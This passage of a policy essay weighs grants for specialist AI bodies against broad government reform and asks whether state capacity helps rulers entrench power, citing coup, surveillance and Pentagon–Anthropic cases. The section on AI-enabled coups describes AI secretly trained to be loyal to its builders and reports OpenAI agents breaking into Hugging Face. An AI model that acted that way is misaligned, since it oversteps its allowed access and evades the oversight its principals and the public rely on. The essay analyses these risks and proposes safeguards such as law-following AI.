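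A specialist AI body also needs the rest of government to clear its staff for secret work, approve its contracts and let it hire. Special hiring authorities can expire. Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) summarises a Senate bill that would extend until 2035 the authority NIST uses to hire critical technical experts. If Congress let that authority lapse, CAISI would have to rely more on the ordinary hiring process.

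Political vulnerability is a reason to discount grants for general state capacity as well as grants for specialist AI bodies. Critics of specialist bodies argue that a hostile government can easily weaken them, and CAISI's troubles support this. But the administration dismantled 18F and the old US Digital Service even more completely, and both worked on government technology in general.

### How much better would broad reform have to be?

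A break-even calculation can show how much these considerations matter. All its inputs are illustrative. Suppose a specialist grant has a 40% chance of success and a broad grant of the same size has a 10% chance. If transformative AI has a median arrival date five years away, as in the earlier comparison of payoff lags, a two-year specialist project has a 76% chance of being in time and an eight-year reform has a 33% chance. The two grants have equal expected value for AI readiness when:

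value of broad success ÷ value of specialist success = (0.40 × 0.76) ÷ (0.10 × 0.33) ≈ 9.2

So broad reform has to be about nine times as valuable as the specialist project when it succeeds. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | How many times as valuable broad reform must be |
|---|---:|
| None | 9.2 |
| Specialist grant has a 20% chance of success | 4.6 |
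| Specialist project takes five years | 6.1 |
| Broad grant has a one-in-three chance of success | 2.8 |
| Broad reform takes two years | 4.0 |
| Median time to transformative AI is two years | 32 |
| Median time to transformative AI is ten years | 6.1 |
| Late projects keep half their value | 5.3 |

The 40% figure is hard to check because few specialist bodies have a record to examine. The British one has done well and the American one has stalled, which fits almost any middling probability. A grant also succeeds only if it achieves something that would not have happened without it. 20% might be more realistic for a campaign to expand CAISI while the White House controls what CAISI can publish.

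The British institute's history is consistent with a lag of about two years. It opened in late 2023, began arranging its hiring exceptions in 2024, and by early 2026 could test a major model within days. A new body with less political support would probably take longer.

The World Bank's one-in-three success rate was for whole projects that governments had agreed to carry out. A foundation usually pays for only part of a campaign, so a 10% success rate seems reasonable for a new federal law. One-third might be reasonable for a willing state such as North Carolina. The eight-year lag applies only to legislation. If an agency can make the change itself in two years, the required ratio falls to four.

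Together, these changes can favor broad reform. If the specialist grant has a one-in-five chance of success, the broad one has a one-in-three chance, and both take two years, the broad grant is better as long as its success is worth more than 0.6 times as much. So a funder should not reject a quick administrative reform backed by a committed governor or agency head just because civil-service reforms are slow on average and often fail.

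A ninefold difference in value is possible because government is much larger than any AI institute. If a hiring reform improved emergency response in ten agencies as much as the specialist grant improved it in one, the reform would pass the test. But a broad reform mostly improves routine work, such as issuing passports, that an AI emergency might never affect.

The value of each grant also depends on how strong the rest of the response is. Suppose a country has a 90% chance of recognising a dangerous AI capability in time and, if it does, a 30% chance of acting on the warning. Its chance of a good response is then 27%. Perfect recognition would raise that to only 30%, while improving the chance of action to 40% would raise it to 36%. Britain may be closer to this position than the United States, whose testing centre is small and no longer publishes. The same funder could therefore sensibly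 favour specialists in the United States and, in Britain, the agencies that act on specialists' warnings.

### Funders who care about more than AI

So far the comparison has left out ordinary benefits, such as quicker permits and cheaper purchasing. Suppose a successful specialist project adds 100 points of AI readiness and no ordinary benefits. A successful broad reform adds 300 points of AI readiness if it arrives in time, plus 300 points of ordinary benefits whenever it arrives. With the original probabilities, the specialist grant has an expected value of 30.4 points. The broad grant has an expected value of 9.9 points for AI readiness and 30 for ordinary benefits.

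| Funder's view of ordinary benefits | Specialist grant | Broad grant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ignores them | 30.4 | 9.9 |
| Counts them at half value | 30.4 | 24.9 |
| Counts them in full | 30.4 | 39.9 |

On these numbers, the specialist grant is much better for a funder who cares only about AI. A funder who wants government to work better for any reason would do more with the broad grant, though three-quarters of its value would then have nothing to do with AI. The broad grant becomes the better choice once the funder counts benefits unrelated to AI at about 68% of their full value.

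Funders who worry mainly about catastrophe would object that the scale is wrong. If a specialist project could noticeably reduce the risk of millions of deaths, its success might be worth thousands of times as much as faster permits, and the permit office's ordinary benefits would hardly affect the comparison. These funders would still have to ask whether broad reform reduces the same risk. A community foundation concerned with local services could reasonably use a very different scale.

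### Options in between

Several proposals would help more than one agency without changing the whole civil service. Suppose a plan to give several agencies the same technical hiring authority has a 25% chance of success and takes two years. Its success would have to be only 1.6 times as valuable as the specialist project's, rather than nine times.

The British class approvals are the best working example. A funder could help American agencies write similar agreements, with standard interviews and regular reports, and publish the results so others could copy them. An agency with its own exception may stop pressing for better general rules, though in Britain the exception spread. The obstacles that slowed US Tech Force also suggest that permission to hire people is of limited use if the agency takes months to bring them in.

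A reserve of experts would avoid some of that delay by screening people before an emergency. Winter and Bullock suggest a corps of private-sector specialists to advise the government when called on. They would also extend the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow outside staff, to cover people from private companies. Watney wants a reserve that could clear engineers quickly and let them move from AI companies into public service and back. As a rough illustration, training 200 experts for ten days a year at $2,000 per person per day would cost $4 million a year. That is cheap, but an AI company might need the same engineers during the same emergency, and OpenAI's staff could not credibly investigate an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The reserve would therefore need many people from universities and firms outside the AI industry.

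Legislatures also need technical staff. Watney would expand Congress's capacity to follow AI progress and oversee the executive branch's use of AI. One idea is to let oversight committees check the reasoning of government AI systems with cryptographic methods that confirm whether a rule was followed without revealing confidential details. Technical staff could also have warned legislators that the cost threshold in California's SB 1047 would soon be out of date. They could do less about the number of laws Congress passes, which Winter and Bullock put at only 27 in 2023. Congress defunded its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so this capacity could be cut too.

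The remaining option is to build a body outside government and bring it in later. METR, an independent group that measures what AI systems can do, already does some of the work of a public testing institute. Watney asks whether more such organisations could grow outside government until it needed them, perhaps with two or three pursuing the same mission in different ways. A foundation can fund them directly, and no president can dismiss their staff. Rockefeller's farm agents are an encouraging precedent for this approach.

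The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said in July 2026 that the AI industry and the Trump administration could both soon support a different kind of specialist body, modelled on FINRA. FINRA is the private, industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. A similar body for AI could pay well and might start quickly, but the companies it regulated would fund it. Winter and Bullock point out that the main proposals for private regulation all rely on a competent government office to supervise the private regulators, and that office would still need money and staff.

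Outside groups have no more right to see a model than the British institute has. If they moved into government, legislators could give them that right, but they would also face the pay limits and hiring delays they had avoided. A funder who hopes for this move should pay early for legal work on how staff would transfer, what they would earn and who could dismiss them.

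## Does a more capable state make power easier to entrench?

Faster hiring, reliable payments and data shared across agencies help whoever governs, so a funder who pays for them has to allow for the chance that a future government will use them to hold on to power permanently. The size of that chance depends on how far a state can become more capable without its rulers becoming freer to do as they like.

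### Two kinds of state power

Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the ability to carry out decisions across society. A Chinese emperor could in principle do what he wanted with any subject, but he had much less infrastructural power because distant subjects were hard to reach. Modern democracies have less despotic power and more infrastructural power. Their leaders can't seize an opponent's house on a whim, but their tax offices can assess almost everyone's income at source, which no state could do before about 1850.

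Combining the two gives four kinds of state:

| | Weak infrastructural power | Strong infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms, which governed through lords, clergy and towns | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies |
| **Strong despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union |

Mann calls the two kinds of power independent only for the purpose of analysis. In practice, he argues, a state that makes more binding rules is more likely to gain despotic power over individuals, and perhaps over marginal minorities. Even in a democracy, an official's secret decision can deprive someone of a benefit or their citizenship. A funder may therefore be unable to pay for one kind of power without adding to the other.

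A country can also move from the bureaucratic type to the authoritarian one just by removing the limits on how it uses its existing tax office, registers and police. New leaders can take over such systems quickly, as DOGE did with federal payment and benefit records.

Mann thinks Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably lost some infrastructural power by being so despotic, since neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. If he is right, that is some comfort, because a government that turns on its people loses some of the willing cooperation that made it capable.

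### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson build those limits into their theory. *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) plots a country's history as a path on a graph, with the power of society on one axis and the power of the state on the other. Where the state is much stronger than society, as in China, the book calls it a Despotic Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. Where the state is too weak to keep order or provide basic services, as in Somalia, the Leviathan is absent. Liberty lasts only in the corridor between them, where a strong society holds a strong state in check. This is a Shackled Leviathan, and Britain is a standard example.

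Staying in the corridor takes constant effort. When a state builds a tax office, people need courts, newspapers and elected representatives strong enough to watch it. Once they have those, they demand more from the state, which then has to grow again. Acemoglu and Robinson call this race the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

The theory implies that the same reform can be safe in one country and dangerous in another. Suppose a country scores 7 for the power of its state and 6 for the power of its society, and leaves the corridor if the gap exceeds 2. A reform that adds 1.5 to the state's score widens the gap to 2.5, so society has to gain at least 0.5 for the country to stay in the corridor. In a country where the state scores 4 and society 6, the same reform narrows the gap. The speed of reform also matters, because a government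 can install a database much faster than citizens can build the institutions to supervise it.

Critics object that "society" isn't one actor and doesn't always want liberty. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) counted clubs and associations in 229 German towns and cities between the wars and found that people joined the Nazi Party faster in places with more of them. The link disappeared in the German states with more stable governments, which suggests that a strong civil society needs decent politics around it. The theory also largely leaves out foreign powers, although West Germany's return to democracy after 1945 began under Allied occupation. Without independent measures of the power of state and society, it is easy to put a country in the corridor simply because it stayed free.

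The book contains no plotted paths, and *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) tries to supply them. Four AI models scored 12 countries from 0 to 10 on each axis, decade by decade, after listing the main events of the period. The exercise cost about $15. Most countries ended up where the book puts them, with Britain and India inside the corridor, Iran and China above it, and Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the weak-state region. The main surprise was Zambia, which ended up inside the corridor because the models scored it higher for its peaceful transfers of power since 1991.

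This is weak evidence for the theory, since the models' training data almost certainly included it. The scoring prompt named the book, and in the one exchange that Songhori prints in full, the model's list of events ends with a note that Acemoglu and Robinson use that period as an example of Britain in the corridor. The models' scores also agreed only moderately with one another. Agreement on changes in state power was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and for India it was 0.16. For most countries, changes in the models' state scores had almost no relationship to human experts' ratings, partly because the experts' measure covers control of territory, which hardly varies in settled states.

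The method is useful for producing a quick first draft of history that shows where the models disagree and historians should look more closely. A funder can't use it to judge how close the United States is to the edge of the corridor, because the corridor's boundaries are only illustrative and the scores stop in 2020.

### Do capable states keep dictators in power?

Comparisons between countries suggest that state capacity helps whoever already holds power. Slater and Fenner (2011) argue in *State Power and Staying Power* that a strong state is the best institutional foundation a dictatorship can have. It helps rulers coerce rivals, raise revenue, register citizens and make people depend on public services. Raising revenue and registering citizens are also ordinary aims of administrative reform.

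Van Ham and Seim (2018), in *Strong States, Weak Elections?*, used 460 elections in 110 authoritarian regimes between 1974 and 2012 to test whether state capacity has opposite effects before and after a change of leader. As expected, they found that rulers of more capable states were less likely to lose an election, presumably because they could rig votes and harass opponents more effectively. But when the opposition did win, more capable states were more likely to become more democratic, since the new government could deliver what it had promised.

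These are correlations, and capable states differ from weak ones in many other ways. Still, the pattern makes sense and matters for a funder. It suggests that state capacity does not inherently favor democracy or dictatorship, and that the same administration can prolong a dictatorship and later stabilize the democracy that replaces it.

Capacity may also protect existing democracies. *Meritocratic Administration and Democratic Stability* (Cornell and Lapuente 2014) argues that democracy is safer where officials get their jobs on merit. If the winners of an election can fill the whole administration with supporters, the losers have more to fear and more reason to break the rules. On this view, the Pendleton Act both helped deliver the post and lowered the stakes of losing an election. This supports civil-service reform, but only the kind that takes control of appointments away from politicians.

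The evidence on digital surveillance is more worrying, and its methods are better. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched Chinese local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI with records of unrest. Places that had just seen protests bought more of it. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, they used the fact that people protest more in good weather. Fine weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought the technology than in places that hadn't.

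*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2021) compares Chinese counties before and after they received a digital surveillance system. Better information made the state more capable in one sense, but worse for its citizens: arrests of activists and spending on public security went up, while the provision of public goods went down. Xu's explanation is that a government that can identify its real opponents has less need to keep everyone else content.

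China was already an authoritarian state in Mann's sense, so neither study can establish whether surveillance would make a democracy authoritarian. Both do show that better information about the population can make rulers who already face few limits harder to remove.

### German officials in 1920 and 1933

German officials faced illegitimate or dangerous new rulers twice in 13 years, and behaved very differently each time. On 13 March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing civil servant, chancellor. The army's leaders would not fire on the rebels, and the elected government fled. But senior ministry officials refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not release money to him. A general strike, which may have involved 12 million workers, shut down transport and power. Kapp gave up after four days.

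Hitler, by contrast, came to office lawfully in January 1933. In March parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let his cabinet make laws without parliament, and on 7 April a new civil-service law removed Jewish officials and political opponents. The great majority of officials kept their jobs and went on working.

The Reich Flight Tax shows how a dictatorship can inherit state capacity. Germany's democratic government introduced it in December 1931 to stop money leaving the country during the Depression. It took a quarter of the assets of rich people who emigrated. The Nazis lowered the threshold in 1934 and used the tax to rob Jews who were trying to escape. Revenue rose from about 1 million Reichsmarks in 1932–33 to about 342 million in 1938–39. The Nazis also used a routine census, in May 1939, to record whether each of a person's four grandparents was Jewish.

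Competence can't explain the difference between 1920 and 1933, because many of the same officials were in post both times. Legality probably explains part of it. Officials trained to obey the law could recognise Kapp as a usurper, while Hitler's orders had the proper signatures. Officials also had less outside support in 1933. In 1920 a strike could bring the country to a halt, but in early 1933 about six million Germans were registered as unemployed, and union leaders doubted a strike would succeed when so many people wanted work.

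The dictatorship damaged the civil service too. In *Government Without Administration* (1988), the historian Jane Caplan describes how party bodies interfered in its work and undermined the order that many officials had hoped Hitler would restore. This fits Mann's suggestion that despotism gradually weakens state capacity, but the damage happened far too slowly to protect the regime's victims.

### What if rulers no longer need people?

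AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation, which defeated Kapp. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, starts from the fact that anyone who seizes power has always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers to march and clerks to release money. If AI systems can do this work, a leader may need only the systems' obedience.

The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could insist that the AI systems used by the army and the government be loyal to him personally rather than to the law. Someone involved in building AI could secretly train it to be loyal to them, and later systems might inherit that loyalty if earlier ones helped design them. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. So the plotters might be leaders of an AI company as easily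 as politicians or generals.

Suppose a coup needs 20 people in key positions, each of whom decides independently and has a 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is 12%. If AI systems that always obey replace 17 of them, it rises to 73%. Real officials watch one another, so refusal can spread, as it did in 1920, and so can obedience, as it did in 1933. Copies of one AI model would be an extreme case, because if one obeys, the rest probably will too.

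No direct evidence supports the argument, because nobody has carried out such a coup. It also depends on governments giving AI control of weapons and essential systems before anyone can check whom the AI serves. But the historical premise is sound, and AI companies have already had trouble controlling their own systems, as OpenAI found when its agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident involved no plotter, but it suggests that the people nominally in charge of an AI system may not know what it will do.

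*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a deliberate plot. It argues that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on those citizens to pay taxes, staff the security forces and comply voluntarily, since governments can't force everyone all the time. Even totalitarian rulers need human agents, who may refuse an order. If AI produced most of the wealth, guarded the state and drafted the laws, voting might continue, but a government would face much weaker consequences for ignoring voters.

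Crime might fall and services improve at first, so many people would welcome the change. States would also feel pressure to adopt AI because their rivals were doing so. Kulveit and colleagues warn that sharing the profits from AI wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because citizens who lived on government payments would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

Their nearest real example is the "rentier state", which funds itself from oil or similar income instead of taxing its people. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and ordinary citizens have less leverage over them. Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over many decades and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. *The Big Oil Change*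 (Andersen and Ross, 2014) replied that oil did hinder democracy after about 1980, once governments, rather than foreign companies, controlled the revenue. Norway was already a firm democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

The comparison with oil states suggests that new state income that doesn't depend on citizens is most dangerous where institutions are already weak when it arrives. But oil states still need human soldiers and clerks. If AI replaced them too, the danger would be greater than it has been in oil states.

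### Two ways out of the corridor

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AI that matches skilled people at most cognitive tasks might push free countries out of the corridor on either side.

On the despotic side, AI makes it easier to watch people. Software could analyse footage from every security camera continuously, whereas today someone looks at the recording after a crime. Governments might then enforce rules that were bearable only because officials often didn't enforce them. Bullock and colleagues give a small example from 2022, when American regulators made Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, a behaviour it had learned from human drivers. Nobody could enforce that rule so strictly against people. AI could also make the judgements that thousands of officials now make, which would leave a few people in control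 of the whole system.

The other danger is an Absent Leviathan. If companies, criminals and private citizens adopt AI faster than the government does, officials may lose track of what is going on. People could hide money in structures too complicated to follow, and billions of AI agents might generate more activity than any agency could monitor. Armed groups could also use AI to organise.

Bullock and colleagues don't estimate which danger is more likely, and the answer may depend largely on how AI spreads. Mann found that states rarely keep a technique of power to themselves. Writing first served the temple bureaucracies of Mesopotamia, but about two thousand years later traders and small city-states were using simple alphabets to rival the empires. A country where only the government and two companies had powerful AI would face quite different risks from one where anybody could download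 it.

### Who rules when the state is weak?

Samuel Hammond, one of the three, makes the case against a weak state at greater length in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan: Part II* (2023). He argues that individual rights developed alongside strong central governments, so a weaker state doesn't necessarily mean a freer people. He expects AI to weaken liberal governments, because companies adopt it faster and constitutions restrict what officials may do with it. The Fifth Amendment would stop an American court from forcing a suspect to face a perfect AI lie detector, but an employer could secretly record a worker and analyse the recording. Weakness could itself lead to despotism, because a government that noticed the threat late might be tempted to clamp down in a totalitarian way.

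Part III, also from the Foundation for American Innovation, extends this scenario to the 2040s. Neighbourhoods buy their own drones and face-recognition networks, cities reincorporate as company towns with checkpoints, and militias rob people in the countryside. Such private rulers owe residents only what a contract provides. Hammond compares the places they run to airports, where people already accept searches and face scanners as a condition of entry.

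His best real example is Uber. He reports that taxis' share of trips in New York and similar markets fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, while private platforms replaced a public commission as the effective regulator. But in 2018 New York capped the number of ride-hailing cars, and it then set minimum pay for their drivers. A capable city government caught up within a few years, which supports the case for state capacity and gives little reason to think that collapse is the default.

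Hammond also cites research by Mastrorocco and Teso on the United States between 1817 and 1905, when the spread of railways and telegraph lines let politicians monitor distant officials, and the federal bureaucracy grew. By the same logic, AI that makes monitoring easier should enlarge the state. This evidence supports the fear of a Despotic Leviathan at least as well as the fear of an absent one.

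Where states are absent, armed groups take their place. Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, studied villages in eastern Congo when the price of coltan, an ore used in electronics, rose sharply. Armed groups settled at the mines, offered protection and collected taxes. Where the valuable mineral was gold, which miners can easily hide, the groups taxed the villages instead. People living under a weak state were therefore still governed, but by groups they had no way to vote out.

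However, eastern Congo is a poor guide to what a slow procurement office might lead to in Ohio. There is strong evidence that absent states are dangerous, but the idea that AI will make the state absent in rich democracies rests mostly on a scenario. Corporate power is the more immediate form of this worry. AI companies had the first warning in all three AI emergencies of 2026, and the government learned of the danger when the companies chose to share it. An agency without its own engineers has to rely on what such companies tell it.

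The case that capacity entrenches power is better supported. Good evidence shows that surveillance helps existing autocracies, and Germany shows that an efficient administration will serve a dictator who comes to power lawfully. But this evidence mostly concerns what happens after the limits on rulers are gone. None of it shows that quicker hiring or better payment systems made a takeover more likely.

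That distinction can decide whether a reform is worth funding. Let q be the chance that an abusive government takes over while the reform is in use, b the reform's benefit under normal government, and h the extra harm it does under an abusive one. If the reform has no effect on q, it is worth having, before counting its cost, when:

q < b ÷ (b + h)

If h is 20 times b, because an entrenched dictatorship could last for decades, the reform does more good than harm only if q is below about 4.8%. At 5%, its expected value is −0.05b. Suppose the takeover itself would do 100 times as much harm as b. If the reform lowers the chance of a takeover from 5% to 4%, perhaps by stopping politicians from handing out government jobs, its expected value rises to +1.16b. If it raises the chance to 6% instead, the value falls to about −1.26b. A funder who worries about entrenched power should therefore pay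 most attention to how a reform affects the chance of a takeover. Cornell and Lapuente's argument about merit hiring is one of the few guides available on that question.

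## Which reforms help in a crisis without helping an abuse of power?

Winter and Bullock raise this problem with their own plan to build government capacity before anyone needs it. Regulators with new powers may look for reasons to use them. Flexibility can also reduce democratic legitimacy. An agency responds faster if it can skip the usual public comment period, but the public then loses a chance to object. Most seriously, a government might use its new capacity to entrench itself and punish its opponents.

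Winter and Bullock reply that deliberately weakening regulators is short-sighted, and that elected politicians should oversee regulators instead. They add that an unprepared government is more likely to run a crash programme to build AI itself, with very little democratic control. Their reply is weakest when the government's own leaders are abusing power, because they name the White House as one of the overseers in the United States.

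For that case, they argue that many kinds of capacity protect citizens without equally increasing the government's power to threaten them. They left out wider emergency powers, such as an expanded Defense Production Act (which lets a president direct private industry for national defence), even though an AI system that escaped human control, or terrorists with an AI-designed virus, would call for quick executive action.

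### Sorting the reforms

A funder can test this argument by asking how much each reform would help in an AI emergency and how much it would help a leader who wanted to abuse power. The ratings below are based on judgement.

| Reform | Help in an emergency | Help to an abusive leader | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | High | Low | Little |
| Staff for legislatures, courts and inspectors general | Moderate | None; they make abuse harder | Little |
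| Faster hiring | Moderate | Low if agencies hire on merit | Yes |
| Easier dismissal of officials | Low | High | Yes |
| Linked government databases | High if many people lose their jobs | High | Yes |
| Automated enforcement | High against machines, low against people | High against people | Yes |
| Emergency powers | High | High | Yes |

Officials can test AI models to learn what attackers may soon be able to do, and the tests give a president no new way to arrest or spy on anyone. The main danger is that a government could hide the results and use a model's hacking abilities itself. Requiring it to share the results with congressional committees would reduce that risk.

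Legislative staff, judges and inspectors general (the watchdogs inside agencies) are rarely the first to respond to an emergency, but they can catch fraud in hurried spending and stop illegal orders. Inspectors general are the most vulnerable of the three because a president can remove them. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen within days of returning to office in 2025. A president cannot dismiss congressional staff, so funding them may have a longer-lasting effect.

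Faster hiring is safe only if agencies choose people for their skills. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*, the Office of Personnel Management's 2025 hiring plan added four essay questions to most federal job applications. One asked how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and priorities. The union AFGE (2026), which sued over this "loyalty question", reports that a judge blocked it nationwide in September 2026 as a likely violation of free speech. If applications included such a question, faster hiring would also let a leader fill the government with supporters sooner.

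Linked databases would help a state pay people who suddenly lost their jobs, because a computer could immediately check their identity and past earnings. But the same links make it easier to find and punish members of a group. Access to such records is already in dispute. In March 2026 a judge found that the facts were still too unclear to decide a challenge to DOGE's access to Labor Department records, according to Mealey's *Summary Judgment Denied For Unions, Government On APA Claims* (2026).

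Safeguards can make a reform worth having even when the risk of an abusive government is considerably higher. In the earlier calculation, a reform whose harm under an abusive government was 20 times its ordinary benefit was worth having only if the chance of such a government was below 4.8%. Suppose agencies may ask one another yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone's earnings qualify them for benefits, but may not copy whole files. If this restriction reduces the benefit by a fifth and the harm by three-quarters, the reform is worth having as long as that chance is below 13.8%.

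The benefits and risks of automated enforcement depend largely on its target. Software that disconnects a hijacked server can act faster than any official, and it threatens few people's rights. Automating fines or benefit cutoffs, however, takes those decisions away from officials who might refuse an unjust order, and few AI emergencies would require it.

### Should presidents be able to dismiss policy officials at will?

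An agency that wants to dismiss a career official normally has to give notice and reasons, and the official can appeal to an independent board. In 2020 President Trump ordered an exception, called Schedule F, for officials who influence policy. He revived it as Schedule Policy/Career on his first day back in office, and the Office of Personnel Management finished the rules in February 2026. Officials in the new category lose the notice procedures and the appeal, but agencies must still generally follow competitive standards when they fill these posts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career*.

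On 3 June the president moved about 8,000 employees into Schedule Policy/Career. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 positions in 54 agencies. The administration had expected to move about 50,000 people.

Supporters argue that voters elect a president to run the government, so officials who shape policy should answer to that president. Trump says the old protections let a "deep state" resist him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will*. Obstruction by a senior official could be dangerous in an emergency, but an agency can usually move that official to other work without dismissing them, so the table rates this reform's help in a crisis as low.

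Opponents fear that officials will stop giving honest advice. Bednar found that the order covers many posts in purchasing, personnel and budgeting, as well as epidemiologists and physicians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An epidemiologist who could lose a job for reporting an unwelcome outbreak may wait for more data, and a contracting officer may find it hard to refuse a company the president favours. The threat of dismissal can have these effects even if nobody is dismissed. Nineteenth-century post offices improved mainly because experienced clerks stayed, which is also evidence against making dismissal easier.

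Supporters could answer that officials whom nobody can remove also endanger democracy. Congress could address much of that concern with a narrower reform that shortens the process for dismissing poor performers but keeps an independent appeal, with a decision due within 30 days. Managers would no longer have to wait many months, and a president would still have to show that the dismissal was for poor work.

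Unions and other groups have sued over the policy. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress meant the exception in the civil-service law for political appointees, not career staff. Bednar suspects that the administration began with a short list of mostly senior posts to improve its chances in court, and would add more later. In August the State Department was already looking for more posts to convert, according to Heckman's *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (2026). Agencies had also begun advertising jobs in the new category, as Wagner's *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (2026) reported.

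The administration also claims a broader power to dismiss career officials directly under Article II of the Constitution, whatever the civil-service law says. In October a federal judge, Jesse Furman, ruled against such dismissals and said the government's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (Wagner, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*, 2026). In December a judge let a challenge to the dismissal of an immigration judge go ahead (Wagner, 2026). If the Supreme Court accepts the Article II argument, Schedule Policy/Career will matter much less, because presidents will be able to dismiss many other officials without it.

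### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow all lawful uses instead.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February 2026 at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both essential and a danger to national security.

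Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The government relied on two laws that let it exclude risky suppliers. Only one earlier public use of either was known, according to the legal site Lawfare. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

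| Issue | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence contracts | A broader supply-chain law from 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes; the law does not require a bad motive |
| Did the government punish its speech? | Yes | No; it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the lack of advance notice unlawful? | Yes | No; any error was harmless |
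| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Part of this split comes from the wording of the two laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the narrower law. But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The California judge thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with any real fear of sabotage. The government had considered declaring Claude essential, kept negotiating a contract after the ban, and later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

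The government first argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivering it, but largely abandoned this claim. The appeals court answered that the military will need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. The same is true of every company that supplies AI. The government conceded in California that Claude itself was no riskier than other models of its kind.

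Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon by arguing that it cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which the California court agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

But a government might need this power in an emergency. If investigators found that a model had a hidden loyalty to its developer, officials should be able to remove it from military systems within days. Karen Henderson, the dissenting appeals judge, would limit the 2018 law to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Her reading would protect a company that openly refuses a contract term, but it might prevent the government from using the law after an accident such as the Hugging Face break-in.

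Congress could write a better rule that lets officials exclude a model without proving a bad motive, but only on evidence of a technical danger. The rule could state that refusing a contract term is not such evidence. An exclusion order could expire after 30 days unless a court extended it. By contrast, the designation that the appeals court upheld was still in force more than eight months after Hegseth made it.

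In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

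The dispute could also make the government less prepared, because a company that fears a designation may be slower to tell officials about problems with its own models.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

Winter and Bullock's most promising answer to this kind of abuse is to let governments use only "law-following" AI. Researchers would develop tests of whether a system refuses illegal orders, and legislators would ban officials from using any system that did badly on them. The aim is to preserve the check that clerks and soldiers now provide when they refuse to help with a coup.

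The proposal would also let lawmakers, rather than a supplier, decide what government AI must not do. Hegseth objected to any company holding a veto over the military, and a limit set by Congress would avoid that problem.

Its hardest problem is that somebody has to decide what the law is. Suppose an official had told an AI system in March to remove Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's computers. Six months later, federal judges still disagreed about whether the ban was legal, so nobody testing the system could have scored its answer with confidence. Designers could make the system refuse only clearly illegal orders, such as one to falsify election results, and refer doubtful ones to a human lawyer. That would stop the crudest abuses, but a careful leader would give orders that were not clearly illegal.

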